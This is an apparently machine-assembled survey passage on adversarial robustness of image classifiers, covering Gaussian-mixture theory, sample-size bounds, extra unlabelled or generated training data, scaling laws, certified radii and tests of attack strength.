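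In their example with 361 coordinates, σ is 1, μ has length 4, ε is 5.7 and δ is 1.2. For the best classifier, θ is zero and g is 1.2, so the robust error is Φ(−2.8), or 0.3%. Without the limit on movement along μ, its robust error is 96%. Almost all of this comes from perturbations that move points far toward the other class or into it.

Limiting the attack also reveals faults that don't show up in ordinary accuracy. If cos θ is 0.95, the classifier's error without an attack is below 0.01%, but g rises to 2.9 and the error under the limited attack is 18%. Shi and Ding calculated that the angle must shrink faster than 1/√d for a classifier to approach the best possible error. A support vector machine they trained on 4,000 points did not align well enough. Keeping only its ten largest weights nearly solved the problem when one coordinate carried the whole signal, but failed when the signal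 was spread over all 361 coordinates, so this fix depends on correct prior knowledge about the signal.

Vilucchio and colleagues draw inputs from a single Gaussian rather than two clouds, and their true rule is linear with weights w*. They in effect set δ to zero. Their "consistent robust error" is the probability that some perturbation within the budget makes the classifier disagree with the label while leaving the true score w*·x unchanged. A second measure, the consistent boundary error, counts only inputs that the classifier got right before the attack.

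If the label is always the sign of w*·x, the two kinds of robust error are related by

consistent robust error at budget ε = ordinary robust error at budget ρε.

For an ℓ2 attacker, ρ is the sine of the angle between the classifier's weights and w*. Suppose the inputs have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the budget is also 1, and the two sets of weights have a correlation of 0.99. Then ρ is 0.14. The classifier's error is 4.5% without an attack, its consistent robust error is 12%, and its ordinary robust error is 68%. A classifier that used w* would also have an ordinary robust error of 68%, even though it would label every input correctly, perturbed or not.

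Requiring a perturbation to leave the true score unchanged is stricter than requiring it to preserve the label, since a point can move closer to the true boundary without crossing it. The error from all label-preserving perturbations therefore lies between the consistent robust error and the ordinary robust error. For photographs, researchers can estimate only the ordinary robust error.

Vilucchio and colleagues also calculate how these errors change as the number of examples n and the dimension d grow in proportion. With more examples per dimension, all the errors fall, but the consistent robust error falls faster than the ordinary one because the learned weights turn toward w*. If the true weights can take any values, the learned weights never align perfectly with w* at a fixed ratio of n to d, so some label-preserving attacks remain possible even against the best estimate the data allow.

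A second model shows the effect of model size. The learner receives p noisy features of d hidden variables. As p increases over a moderate range, the consistent robust error falls but the consistent boundary error rises. Both trends reverse when p is extremely large compared with n.

They checked the theory on MNIST images of 0s and 1s and on Fashion-MNIST images of sandals and ankle boots, and found similar trends. But the labels came from a linear classifier they had fitted to random features of the images, which gave them an exact labeling rule to hold fixed, as in the Gaussian model. The test shows that the trends hold for more realistic inputs, but not that they hold for labels people assign.

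### What people's answers could settle

The attack on the truncated mixture could check true labels automatically. No automatic check exists for perturbed photographs, but people can check individual images. The most direct experiment would show people the attacked images that a network gets wrong. The best CIFAR-10 network in Zhang and Evans's comparison had a robust error of 34% at a perturbation budget of 8/255. If people still gave the original label to nearly all of the images behind that figure, changed labels could not explain the network's weakness. If people gave a third of them a different label, the confirmed failures would be only about 23% of all test images. The experimenters would then need to attack that third again, because another perturbation might fool the network without changing the label. Some studies of how robustness scales with data and computing already measure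 human accuracy on attacked images.

People could also try to edit images within the perturbation budget so that the correct label changes, as Tramèr and colleagues did for MNIST. The share of images on which they succeeded would set an upper limit on the robust accuracy of any classifier that agrees with people. A low share might only mean that the method was poor. At a budget of 0.4, a program changed the label of 37% of digits, while a person editing by hand changed 88%.

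## Whether predictions about sample size hold for image classifiers

The Gaussian theory predicts that a classifier needs more training examples to be robust than to be accurate. Schmidt and colleagues tested this on images by training networks on nested subsets of MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 and attacking them with 20 steps of PGD. For each subset size and attack budget, they kept the best accuracy that any of their networks reached, because they wanted to learn about the data rather than about one network.

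On all three datasets, classifiers needed many more training images to reach a given accuracy under attack than without one. The difference was clearest on SVHN because it has more than 600,000 training images. As the training set grew, ordinary accuracy on SVHN stopped rising well before robust accuracy did.

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and adversarially trained networks overfitted them. Under attack, one such network classified nearly all of its training images correctly but only 47% of the test images. That 47% was the best published score in 2018. The network classified about 87% of unaltered test images correctly.

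MNIST was much easier, with about 90% robust accuracy on test digits. Schmidt and colleagues suspected that the reason was its pixels, which are close to black or white, like the coordinates in their two-valued model. To test this, they replaced a network's first layer with a fixed one that turns each pixel value x into two numbers, max(0, x − ε) and max(0, x − (1 − ε)). If an attacker raises a black pixel by ε or less, both numbers stay at zero, so attacks on the black background have no effect. Networks with this layer needed far fewer training digits to become robust. The original network could have learned such a layer, so fixing it in advance reduced the number of examples needed without letting the network compute anything new.

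### Extra images without labels

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved that in the Gaussian model nearly all of the additional examples can be unlabelled. Their method, self-training, learns a classifier from a few labelled points and uses it to guess labels for the unlabelled points. It then multiplies each unlabelled point by its guessed label and averages the results. If a share p of the guesses is right, the average is about (2p − 1)μ plus noise that shrinks as the number of points grows.

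In the earlier example with 10,000 coordinates and σ = 6, a classifier trained on one labelled point guesses right 99.7% of the time. Adding 100 unlabelled points with these guessed labels gives a final classifier with a robust error of about 1 in 100,000 at a budget of 0.75, nearly as good as with 100 labelled points. If only 60% of the guessed labels were right, the signal would shrink to 0.2μ and the method would need roughly 25 times as many points. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) also proves that one label and enough unlabelled points suffice in this model.

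Carmon and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10 by adding 500,000 unlabelled photographs from the collection CIFAR-10 was drawn from. They used an ordinary classifier to label the photographs, then adversarially trained a second network on both sets of images. At a budget of 8/255, its robust accuracy was 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for the best comparable network trained without the extra photographs. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reported similar scores using photographs from the same collection.

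SVHN allowed a more direct test because its extra images have labels, which the researchers could hide. At a budget of 4/255, adding 531,000 images without their labels raised robust accuracy from 75.3% to 86.0%, compared with 86.4% when the true labels were included. The finding that labels hardly mattered is better evidence for the Gaussian account than the finding that more data helped, which almost anyone would have guessed.

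The extra images have to be relevant, though. In the Gaussian model, if only half of the unlabelled points carry signal, self-training needs about four times as many points in total. On CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues still saw a clear gain when half of the added images were random. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that going from 200,000 to 500,000 extra images raised robust accuracy by 1.83 points, but that a smaller share of the images belongs to CIFAR-10's classes as more are extracted.

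In the Gaussian model, plain averaging becomes robust once it has enough examples, without any adversarial training. Image networks, however, become more robust with more data only if they are trained for robustness. When Carmon and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way on the same 550,000 images, it classified 96.4% of unaltered images correctly but 0% of attacked ones. Richardson and Weiss likewise found that a million samples from their fitted mixtures did not make ordinary CNNs significantly more robust.

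### Generated images and the current record

Researchers soon ran out of suitable photographs and turned to image generators. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process* (Ouyang, Xie and Cheng, 2023) reports that Gowal and colleagues set a CIFAR-10 record in 2021 with 100 million generated images. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists their best network at 66.10% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks. Later networks trained on generated images reached 70.69% and then 71.07%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports 73.71% for a network trained on 500 million samples.

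That network still ranked first for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026). A Swin-L transformer by Xu and colleagues ranked first for ImageNet. *VanillaBench* (July 2026) counts 98 robust models on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list at this budget, none from after 2024.

It is surprising under the Gaussian model that generated images help at all, because the generators learned only from CIFAR-10's own training images. Someone who estimates μ from one Gaussian example, draws a million new points around that estimate and averages them gets the same noisy estimate back. Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound applies to every procedure that starts from the same examples, including this one.

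Generated images could therefore help only because earlier networks had not extracted all the useful information in the 50,000 photographs, or because a generator's design builds in useful knowledge about images. In either case, the 47% reached in 2018 was well below the limit set by the size of the dataset. Schmidt and colleagues had suggested that CIFAR-10 might be too small for a standard convolutional network to become robust, which may be right, but that limit does not apply to every learning method.

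Ouyang and colleagues prove that artificial points can help in the Gaussian model, and that the best ones do not follow the distribution of the real data. Against an ℓ∞ attacker, the means of the artificial classes should lie along μ with every coordinate reduced by ε, and the farther apart the two classes are, the better. But generating such points requires knowing the direction of μ, which the learner does not know.

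### How fast robustness grows with data

Bartoldson and colleagues measured the rate of improvement in more than 200 training runs, varying the size of the network, the number of generated images and their quality. For perfectly realistic images, they fitted the formula

loss = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48,

where N is the number of weights in the network and D the number of training images. The loss combines errors with and without an attack, and a second fitted formula converts it into robust accuracy.

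With an exponent of 0.23, doubling the data reduces the middle term by only 15%, and halving that term takes about 20 times as many images. Going from 100 million to a billion images would add about 4 points of robust accuracy. The constant 0.48, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%, remains however large N and D become.

Robust error falls much faster with sample size in the simple Gaussian model. In the example with σ = 6 and a budget of 0.75, the robust error of averaging falls from about 50% with 20 labelled examples to 1.7% with 40. The learner only has to estimate one vector, and the problem is solved once the noise in that estimate is small enough. Photographs contain many kinds of object, pose and background, some of them rare, and a learner may have to learn each one separately. A Gaussian mixture with many components of unequal size might show the same gradual improvement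 as photographs.

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) also found slow improvement, but against attacks that had no limit on perturbation size and did not use the model's gradients, such as geometric masks, corruptions and changes of artistic style. They tested 36 published image models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. On average, ten times as much training data lowered the attacks' success rate by 3.2 percentage points. By their formula, the rate falls from about 36% at the smallest dataset to 23% at the largest.

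Even that may overstate the effect of data, because the models trained on more data also tended to be larger, and the formula does not separate the effect of data from that of model size. Some models trained on carefully selected images did better than others trained on far more images. The study provides little evidence about the theorem of Schmidt and colleagues, because its attacks were not worst-case perturbations of limited size.

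### People and the 90% ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether the 90% ceiling comes from images that the attack has changed beyond recognition. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked test images, out of 10,000, that the team's best network got wrong. If people would label all the others correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, very close to the fitted ceiling.

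I would not put much weight on the match.

The ceiling was extrapolated from networks that performed far below it, and the human figure is based on the assumption that people would have classified 7,371 images correctly, though nobody labelled them. The attack was also designed to fool the network, so one designed to fool people might have fooled them more often.

Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four labellers, or one confident person, gave the original label. By this rule, 727 of the network's 2,629 failures (about 28%) were on invalid images, meaning changed or unrecognisable ones. In 39% of those, most people chose the same wrong class as the network. The remaining 1,902 failures, 19% of the test set, are real ones. Three people from one team are a small panel, but the proportions would have to be very different for invalid images to explain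 most of the weakness.

### The square root of the dimension

As the Gaussian theory predicts, robustness took more data than accuracy in the experiments. The theorem also predicts that, for a fixed budget, the number of examples needed grows roughly as √d, but none of the image experiments described here has shown this. CIFAR-10 and SVHN images both have 3,072 values, so varying the number of images does not show the effect of changing d. MNIST images have 784 values, but MNIST differs from the other two datasets in too many other ways for a comparison.

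A test would be hard to design because it would require a series of image sets with more and more independent detail, all equally easy to learn without an attacker. In the theorem, every new coordinate adds its own signal and its own independent noise, and the noise level rises with d so that ordinary learning stays equally easy. Enlarging each photograph by copying its pixels raises d without making the task harder, because a classifier can average the copies and recover the original. Photographs taken at higher resolution do not meet the theorem's conditions either, since their neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

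Kumano derives the same rate for a linear transformer, a simplified transformer that adapts to a new task from labelled examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. The model needs one example to come within a fixed distance of the lowest possible error in ordinary prediction, and on the order of √d examples in robust prediction. Kumano's bound on the excess robust error is proportional to 1/√T + 1/N, where T is the number of training tasks and N is the number of examples from the new task. More training tasks reduce only the first term, so they may not make up for a shortage of examples.

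Kumano also proves that, for linear transformers on Gaussian mixtures, more data cannot always make up for training without attacks. If all the informative directions have the same variance, as in the model of Schmidt and colleagues, a transformer trained this way still ends up with the most robust classifier. If their variances differ, its robust error stays above the minimum even with unlimited tasks and examples. Kumano leaves non-Gaussian inputs to future work, so the proof does not cover photographs.

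On photographs from Caltech-256, adversarial training raised the transformers' accuracy under attack from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered their ordinary accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. The experiment compared two ways of training, so its results support the theory's claim about adversarial training but do not test the √d rate.

### When only means and covariances matter

A formula derived for Gaussian data could still hold for photographs if the learner's error depended only on their means and covariances. For a linear classifier this is often nearly true. Its score is a sum of thousands of weighted coordinates, and the sum is close to normal, even when the coordinates are not, as long as no small group of them dominates and they are not too strongly dependent. The error then depends only on the mean and variance of the score, which are determined by the means and covariances of the data. An attacker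 subtracts ε‖w‖∗ from the score whatever the data distribution, so for fixed weights the same is true of robust error.

The argument fails if a few coordinates have most of the weight in the sum, or if something non-Gaussian affects all of them at once, such as a random brightness that multiplies the whole image. It also fails if the learner transforms the coordinates before adding them up. For example, on the two-valued data of Schmidt and colleagues, a classifier that first rounds the coordinates doesn't need the extra examples that linear classifiers need. Deep networks transform their inputs in many layers, so there is no general reason to expect them to need as many examples on photographs as on Gaussian data with the same covariances.

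### Predictions that more data does harm

Two papers from 2020 use the Gaussian model to argue that more data can make results worse, as measured by loss on unaltered data rather than by robust error. Chen, Min and colleagues, in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, compare a robust classifier with an ordinary one. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* looks at the robust classifier alone.

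Both papers use the linear loss and keep every weight between −W and W. Let u be the average of yx in one coordinate of the training set. Robust training then chooses the weight w that maximises

wu − ε|w|.

The best weight is W if u is above ε, −W if u is below −ε, and zero in between. Suppose μ = 1, σ = 2 and ε = 1.5. With four examples, u is noisy, and the weight is positive in 31% of training sets and negative in 0.6%. With 100 examples, u is nearly always close to 1, and the weight is zero in more than 99% of training sets. The classifier gets worse on unaltered data with more examples because training correctly gives no weight to a coordinate that is useless against such a strong attacker.

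*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* also describes a middle range of budgets, slightly below μ, where the loss falls, rises and falls again as data are added. This does not follow from the paper's own definition of the robust classifier. When the budget ε is below μ, more data always makes a positive weight more likely and a negative one less likely, so the expected loss can only fall. Chen and colleagues' result has a milder version of this problem. They find that for budgets above μ the gap approaches 2Wμ per coordinate, which would require a final weight of −W, the worst possible choice under attack. The correct final weight is zero, which gives a gap of Wμ per coordinate, but the gap still grows with more data.

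Chen and colleagues show that for weaker attackers, the gap between the robust and ordinary classifiers first widens and later closes as training examples are added, because the ordinary classifier learns faster. With a mean of 0.03 in every coordinate, σ = 1 and an attack budget of 0.015, the gap keeps widening up to at least 1,667 examples.

*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* gives another example that does not depend on the linear loss. Points from opposite classes are paired directly across a line, each at a distance μ from it. If the attack budget is more than 2μ, protecting a training point requires moving the boundary past the opposite point, which the classifier then gets wrong even without an attack. Each new location in the training data adds such an error, so the ordinary error rises from zero toward 50%.

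In the image experiments at normal budgets, adversarially trained networks had higher ordinary accuracy with more data. On SVHN, their accuracy rose from 94.7% to 97.1% when Carmon and colleagues added the unlabelled images. On CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues' network reached 89.7%, against 84.9% for the one trained without extra photographs. However, Chen and colleagues cite earlier experiments, including those of Tsipras and colleagues, as evidence that more data in adversarial training might lower ordinary accuracy.

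The gains on SVHN and CIFAR-10 are consistent with the Gaussian theory, which predicts that more data will help when the budget is small compared with the distance between the classes. To test whether more data can hurt, an experimenter would have to train on growing subsets of photographs at budgets several times larger than usual. Training would have to start from weights that are already robust, since networks with random starting weights may learn nothing at such budgets.

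## What can replace the known density when the data are images

Researchers have no formula for the density of photographs, but they have found ways to recover some of the information it would provide. Each method adds its own assumption.

| Substitute | What researchers can then compute | What they must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that only shift the photograph | Importance weights | A small shift changes neither the label nor the density |
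| Images from a reversible generator | The lowest possible ordinary error | The generated images are distributed like the photographs |
| A Gaussian mixture fitted to a network's features | A distance within which the answer cannot change | A limit on how much the network magnifies small changes |
| Adversarial examples planted in a real network | Whether an attack finds an example that exists | Planted examples are about as hard to find as natural ones |

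### Shifts that make the density cancel

An importance weight is a ratio of densities, so it can be known even when the densities are not. Werpachowski and colleagues used this to extend their overfitting test from Gaussian data to ImageNet. They assumed that shifting a photograph by a few pixels changes neither its density nor its true class, and they built an attack that makes only such shifts.

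Standard ImageNet classifiers scale each photograph so that its shorter side has 256 pixels, then cut out the central square of 224 × 224. Moving the cropping window shifts the picture without leaving blank edges. The attack tries all 120 shifts of up to five pixels in each direction and picks the one that makes the classifier most confident in a wrong answer. If no shift causes an error, or if the classifier was already wrong, the attack leaves the image unshifted.

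Suppose the attack moves n different crops onto the same misclassified crop x. If they all have the density ρ, the density at x after the attack is ρ + nρ, and the weight is

h = ρ / (ρ + nρ) = 1 / (1 + n).

The unknown ρ cancels. A mistake that the attack created has n ≥ 1, so its weight is at most 1/2. A mistake that three crops lead to has a weight of 1/4.

Counting n requires finding the shift the attack would choose at each neighbour of x, which depends on that neighbour's own neighbours. This chain is three shifts long, so a limit of five pixels needs crops up to 15 pixels from the centre. The margin around the central square is 16 pixels, which is why Werpachowski and colleagues stopped at five.

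The equal-density assumption rules out MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the objects are centred and a shifted image is less typical than the original. ImageNet's collectors had no strict rule about centring, but photographers tend to put their subject near the middle, so the assumption is only approximately true for ImageNet. The experiments do not measure the resulting error.

### A null result from a weak test

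As a check, Werpachowski and colleagues applied the test to the 1,271,167 photographs used to train VGG16, a standard convolutional network. The test should have rejected independence on these images, and it did, with 99.9994% confidence. This result came only from the attack described above. A version that chose the smallest successful shift and two that shifted at random detected nothing. They had picked the best version partly by its results on these same images, but a choice among four versions cannot explain a p-value of 0.000006.

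On the ImageNet test set, the p-value for VGG16 was 0.96. They also trained ResNet50, another standard network, 120 times and averaged each image's result over all the runs, to test for overfitting by the architecture and training procedure rather than by one particular network. This gave a p-value of 1.

One would expect these p-values if nobody had overfitted to the test set, but also if the test were too weak to detect it. Werpachowski and colleagues acknowledge this second possibility and report that, on samples of training images about as large as the test set, the test missed the overfitting that it found on the full training set.

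Their formula for the p-value shows how weak the test is. If the average and variance of the differences Tᵢ stay the same, ln(3/p) grows in proportion to the number of images. The p-value was 0.000006 on 1.27 million training images, so reaching 0.05 would take about 400,000. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images, and with that many *training* images the p-value would be 1. Researchers' choices among networks should leave a much fainter trace than training does, so the test would almost certainly have found nothing even if that trace was there.

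Werpachowski and colleagues give two other reasons to doubt that ImageNet classifiers had overfitted, and both are better evidence than the p-values. It is hard to overfit by hand to such a large test set, and for years training was so expensive that researchers had tried relatively few architectures.

### Images with a computable best error

Another option is to keep ordinary test methods and replace the photographs with generated images. *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* (Theisen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses normalizing flows, which are image generators in which every step can be reversed. Each class starts as a Gaussian with its own mean and a covariance Σ shared by all classes. A single learned function T turns a Gaussian point z into an image x = T(z), and because T is reversible, each image comes from exactly one z.

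The lowest possible ordinary error is the same for the images as for the Gaussian points. Around any point, T stretches or squeezes space by some factor, and the density of every class is divided by that same factor. If "cat" is three times as probable as "dog" at z, it is still three times as probable at T(z). The best classifier for the images therefore undoes T, picks the most probable class and is wrong exactly as often as before. For two equally common classes with means μ₁ and μ₂, the error is

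Φ(−½ ‖Σ^(−1/2)(μ₁ − μ₂)‖₂).

There is no such formula for more classes, but the boundaries between Gaussians with a shared covariance are flat, so the answer can be computed accurately by numerical methods. For ten classes, the calculation involves only nine dimensions, however many pixels the images have. Memory still limited Theisen and colleagues to images of 32 × 32 pixels.

The difficulty of the task is also adjustable. Multiplying Σ by a factor above 1 makes the classes overlap more, which raises the lowest possible error, and the same T still produces images. The experiments used 60,000 training images generated for several such versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Convolutional networks came close to the lowest possible error on the easier versions. On the harder ones, their error was clearly above it, a gap that nobody could have measured on the original images.

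### Why the best robust error does not carry over

A reversible function preserves the odds between classes but not the distances between points, and robust error depends on distances. Suppose z has two coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1. The first has mean +3 or −3 depending on the class, and the second is noise. If T divides the first coordinate by 100 and multiplies the second by 100, the ordinary error of the best classifier stays at 0.13%, but the ℓ2 budget an attacker needs to raise the robust error to 50% falls from 3 to 0.03. This T also preserves volume, so the density at T(z) is the same as the density at z.

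A real flow distorts space differently at every point, so the round set of allowed perturbations around an image corresponds to a distorted region around z. Checking whether that region reaches another class requires a search, much like attacking a neural network. Researchers can still compute a limit on robust error if they know how much the generator stretches distances, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues did with their generators of digits and ImageNet classes.

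A flow gives the density of any perturbed image, so a researcher could check whether an attack has changed the most probable class. Importance weights for a gradient attack would be harder to compute. The weight at a misclassified image depends on every image that the attack would move there, and on how much the attack compresses the space around them. Werpachowski and colleagues avoided this difficulty in their Gaussian experiments by using linear classifiers, but a deep network's gradient changes direction from image to image.

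The flow may also not have learned the right distribution. Theisen and colleagues computed the lowest possible error under the flow for 11 image collections and listed it with the best published error. For CIFAR-10, the flow's minimum was 2.46%, but a real network had reached 0.3%. No classifier can beat the true minimum, so the flow's classes must overlap more than the real ones. In six of the 11 collections, the best published error was below the flow's minimum.

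For MNIST, the flow's minimum error was 0.01%. This could be correct, since it is below the best published error of 0.16%, but Theisen and colleagues acknowledge that there is no obvious way to tell how close such a figure is to the truth. A flow's minimum is only a guess for photographs, but it is exact for the images the flow generates, where it is as useful as the formula for a Gaussian mixture or for Richardson and Weiss's fitted faces and digits.

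### A Gaussian mixture in feature space

Pixels of photographs are far from Gaussian, but the outputs of a trained network may not be. Emmanouilidis and colleagues pass each photograph through a pretrained network, which turns it into a list of 128 features, and fit one Gaussian to the features of each class. Their classifier, ELLIPS, gives class i the score

sᵢ(z) = −(z − μᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (z − μᵢ) − ln det Σᵢ + 2 ln πᵢ,

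where z is the feature list and πᵢ is the share of the data in class i. Apart from a constant, this is twice the logarithm of the class's density times its frequency, so choosing the highest score is the Bayes-optimal rule for the fitted mixture. Statisticians have long used it under the name quadratic discriminant analysis.

Because the scores are quadratic, one can calculate how far z must move before the answer can change. Let m be the winner's lead over the runner-up. A movement of length r can reduce the lead over any rival by at most 2cr + ar². Here c is the largest value, over all rivals, of ‖Σ∗⁻¹(z − μ∗) − Σᵢ⁻¹(z − μᵢ)‖₂, with ∗ marking the winner, and it measures how steeply the lead falls. The number a accounts for curvature and is zero unless some rival spreads more widely than the winner in some direction. Setting the reduction equal to m gives the certified radius

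r = m / (c + √(c² + am)).

For two Gaussian classes with means +3 and −3 and σ = 1, a point at +3 has m = 36, c = 6 and a = 0. The radius is 36/12 = 3, exactly the distance to the boundary. If the winning class instead has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an equally common rival has mean 6 and standard deviation 2, a point at 0 has m = 10.4, c = 1.5 and a = 0.75, which gives a radius of 2.2. Without the curvature term a, the formula would give 3.5, a false guarantee because the boundary with the rival class is at 2.2.

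### From features to pixels

An attacker changes pixels, so the feature radius has to be converted to a radius in pixels. If the network magnifies every small change near an image by at most a factor of L, a pixel perturbation of length δ moves the features by at most Lδ, and dividing the feature radius by L gives a guaranteed pixel radius. With a feature radius of 3 and an L of 10, no ℓ2 perturbation up to 0.3 changes the classifier's answer.

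The certified radius depends on L, which nobody knows exactly for a large network. Emmanouilidis and colleagues estimate it with CLEVER, a method that samples points near the image and extrapolates from the steepest slopes it finds. If the sample misses a steeper spot, the estimate is too low and the certified radius is too large. With an estimated L, the radius is therefore a well-founded prediction rather than a proof, and an attack that fooled the classifier inside it would show that the estimate was wrong.

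The radius is valid for this classifier even if the features are not Gaussian, because its derivation does not use their distribution. The Gaussian assumption matters for accuracy, since the classifier is the best one only if the mixture fits, and for predicting from the fitted mixture how many real images the classifier can certify. Emmanouilidis and colleagues prove that if the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real features to the mixture is at most κ, the certified accuracy is at most √(κ/2) lower on the real features than on the mixture.

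That allowance grows quickly, already reaching 10 percentage points at a divergence of 0.02. If the 128 features were independent and each added 0.001, the total divergence would be 0.128 and the allowance 25 points. As evidence that the mixture fits, Emmanouilidis and colleagues report that every class in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet passed Mardia's test, which checks for asymmetry and for tails that are too heavy or too light. A pass means that the test found no clear departure of those two kinds, but it does not measure κ.

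On CIFAR-10, the classifier was right on 90.1% of unaltered images. Its certified accuracy under ℓ2 budgets of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 was 84.5%, 78.2% and 40.5%, compared with 81.0%, 60.2% and 39.5% for the best earlier methods in the comparison. On ImageNet, its certified accuracy was 45.7% at a budget of 1 and 31.1% at a budget of 2, well below the 67.0% and 42.2% of a method that first cleans the image with a diffusion model. That method took 36 minutes per image, while the Gaussian one took less than three.

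It is hard to say how much of this success comes from Gaussian structure. The pretrained network was a version of CLIP, an image model trained on captioned pictures, that other researchers had already adversarially trained. Emmanouilidis and colleagues then trained extra layers on top to make each class's features closer to Gaussian and equally spread in all directions. A different classifier on the same features might have done nearly as well. They list the need for this extra training as a limitation, along with the restriction to ℓ2 attacks.

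SynBench (Ko and colleagues) sends Gaussian points rather than photographs through a pretrained network. The two classes differ only in mean brightness, which is slightly higher at every pixel for one class, and each pixel has independent noise. The resulting score can help choose a setting for training a robust classifier on the network's features. In one case, this raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.1 on a corrupted version of it. These gains are small, but it is surprising that a score computed from noise images is useful for photographs at all.

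### Planting an example that an attack must find

To test an attack, Zimmermann and colleagues give a defended network a new last layer that turns points at the limit of the perturbation budget into adversarial examples. The main difficulty is making these planted examples neither too easy nor too hard to find.

If the planted examples fill 1% of the allowed region around an image, an attack that makes 200 random guesses succeeds 87% of the time, so a high score is weak evidence that the attack is good. If they fill 0.1%, random guessing succeeds only 18% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore run a random attack alongside the real one, with about as many tries. Training the new layer on more points inside the budget, or placing its boundary closer to the planted examples, makes the test harder. They advise starting with the hardest version and relaxing it until the attack finds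 nearly every planted example. If no version allows this, or if random guessing does about as well, the attack has failed the test. In their own evaluation, an attack passed if it succeeded on at least 95% of images.

The new layer is also rescaled so that its outputs cover the same range as the old ones. Some weak attacks fail simply because a network's outputs are very large or very small, and they would pass a planted test that removed this obstacle.

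Three of the 13 defences that Zimmermann and colleagues examined include a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. An attack on such a defence has to fool the classifier and escape the detector, so the test must plant examples that the detector accepts. An attack that ignores the detector might still pass if the detector rarely rejects anything in the modified task. The researchers therefore add a reversed test, in which the attack must find an example that the detector rejects. Only an attack that takes the detector into account should pass both tests.

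### What the planted tests caught and missed

Of the 11 defences whose original attacks failed the test, two were still unbroken. For one of these, the attack found a planted example for only 4% of images. Zimmermann and colleagues traced this to a bug that kept changing some of the network's internal statistics during the attack. After they fixed the bug and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted example. The defence's robust accuracy fell from the published 60.15% to 1% or less.

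The original attack on the other unbroken defence did not target its detector, and scored 26% on the ordinary test and 63% on the reversed one. An attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector scored 99% and cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. One used sound attack code incorrectly, pushing each image away from the network's answer rather than from the true label. When the network was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test could not reveal this mistake because the modified network classifies every original image correctly. In the other evaluation, random guessing found planted examples for more than 75% of images, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test harder.

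Four of the stronger attacks that later broke these defences also failed the test, so an attack can expose a weak defence and still miss many adversarial examples. When an attack scores low on the test, any high robustness measured with it is unreliable. Low robustness measurements are still valid, because every adversarial example the attack found is real.

Zimmermann and colleagues stress that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient. The planted examples come from random points at the limit of the budget, and a network's own adversarial examples may be harder to reach. The test also doesn't measure robust error, so it can't show how many of the network's own adversarial examples an attack missed. On a Gaussian mixture with a linear classifier, one can compute the exact share of points that have an adversarial example. If that share is 50% and an attack fools the classifier on 40%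 of points, the attack has missed a fifth of the vulnerable points.

### Judging attacks by other attacks

*Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) still describes an adequate attack as critical to any evaluation of robustness.

Defences that clean an image with a diffusion model before classifying it are a current example. According to *AMRM-Pure* (2026), several studies have found that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of these defences because it cannot follow their gradients properly.

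Without a known answer, researchers compare attacks with one another. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) ran 102 attack implementations on the same networks. It scored each attack by how close it came to the smallest successful perturbation that any attack had found for each image. Different implementations of the same attack gave noticeably different results, and the study found five programming errors in the code.

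In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) used such scores to assemble teams of attacks. They chose the teams on 17 networks and tested them on 13 others, with up to 12,000 passes through the network per image. At the standard budgets, the teams did at least as well as AutoAttack in 28 of 39 comparisons. The largest improvement under an ℓ2 budget was on an ImageNet network, whose measured robust accuracy fell from 20.3% to 15.5%. Under ℓ∞ budgets, AutoAttack was better by an average of 0.2 percentage points. Weak attacks have therefore probably not inflated the published ℓ∞ scores of ordinary adversarially trained networks by much.

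That conclusion holds only relative to the attacks in the pool. A perfect score means that an attack matched the best of the others, and they may all have missed the same examples. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge this and add that their pool contains only gradient-based attacks, so it is not a fair test of defences that hide their gradients.

Gaussian data could supply the missing reference. For a linear classifier, a formula gives the smallest successful perturbation for every point. When two classes have different covariances, the boundary is quadratic, and finding the smallest perturbation is a standard numerical problem. An experimenter could run the whole pool of attacks on such classifiers and measure how far the best result is from the true minimum.

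A good result there might not carry over to defended networks, which are harder to attack. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) found a large difference of this kind when they asked language models to break defences on their own. One system broke 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code. A stronger language model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences, so the system that did better on the exercises did worse on the real ones.
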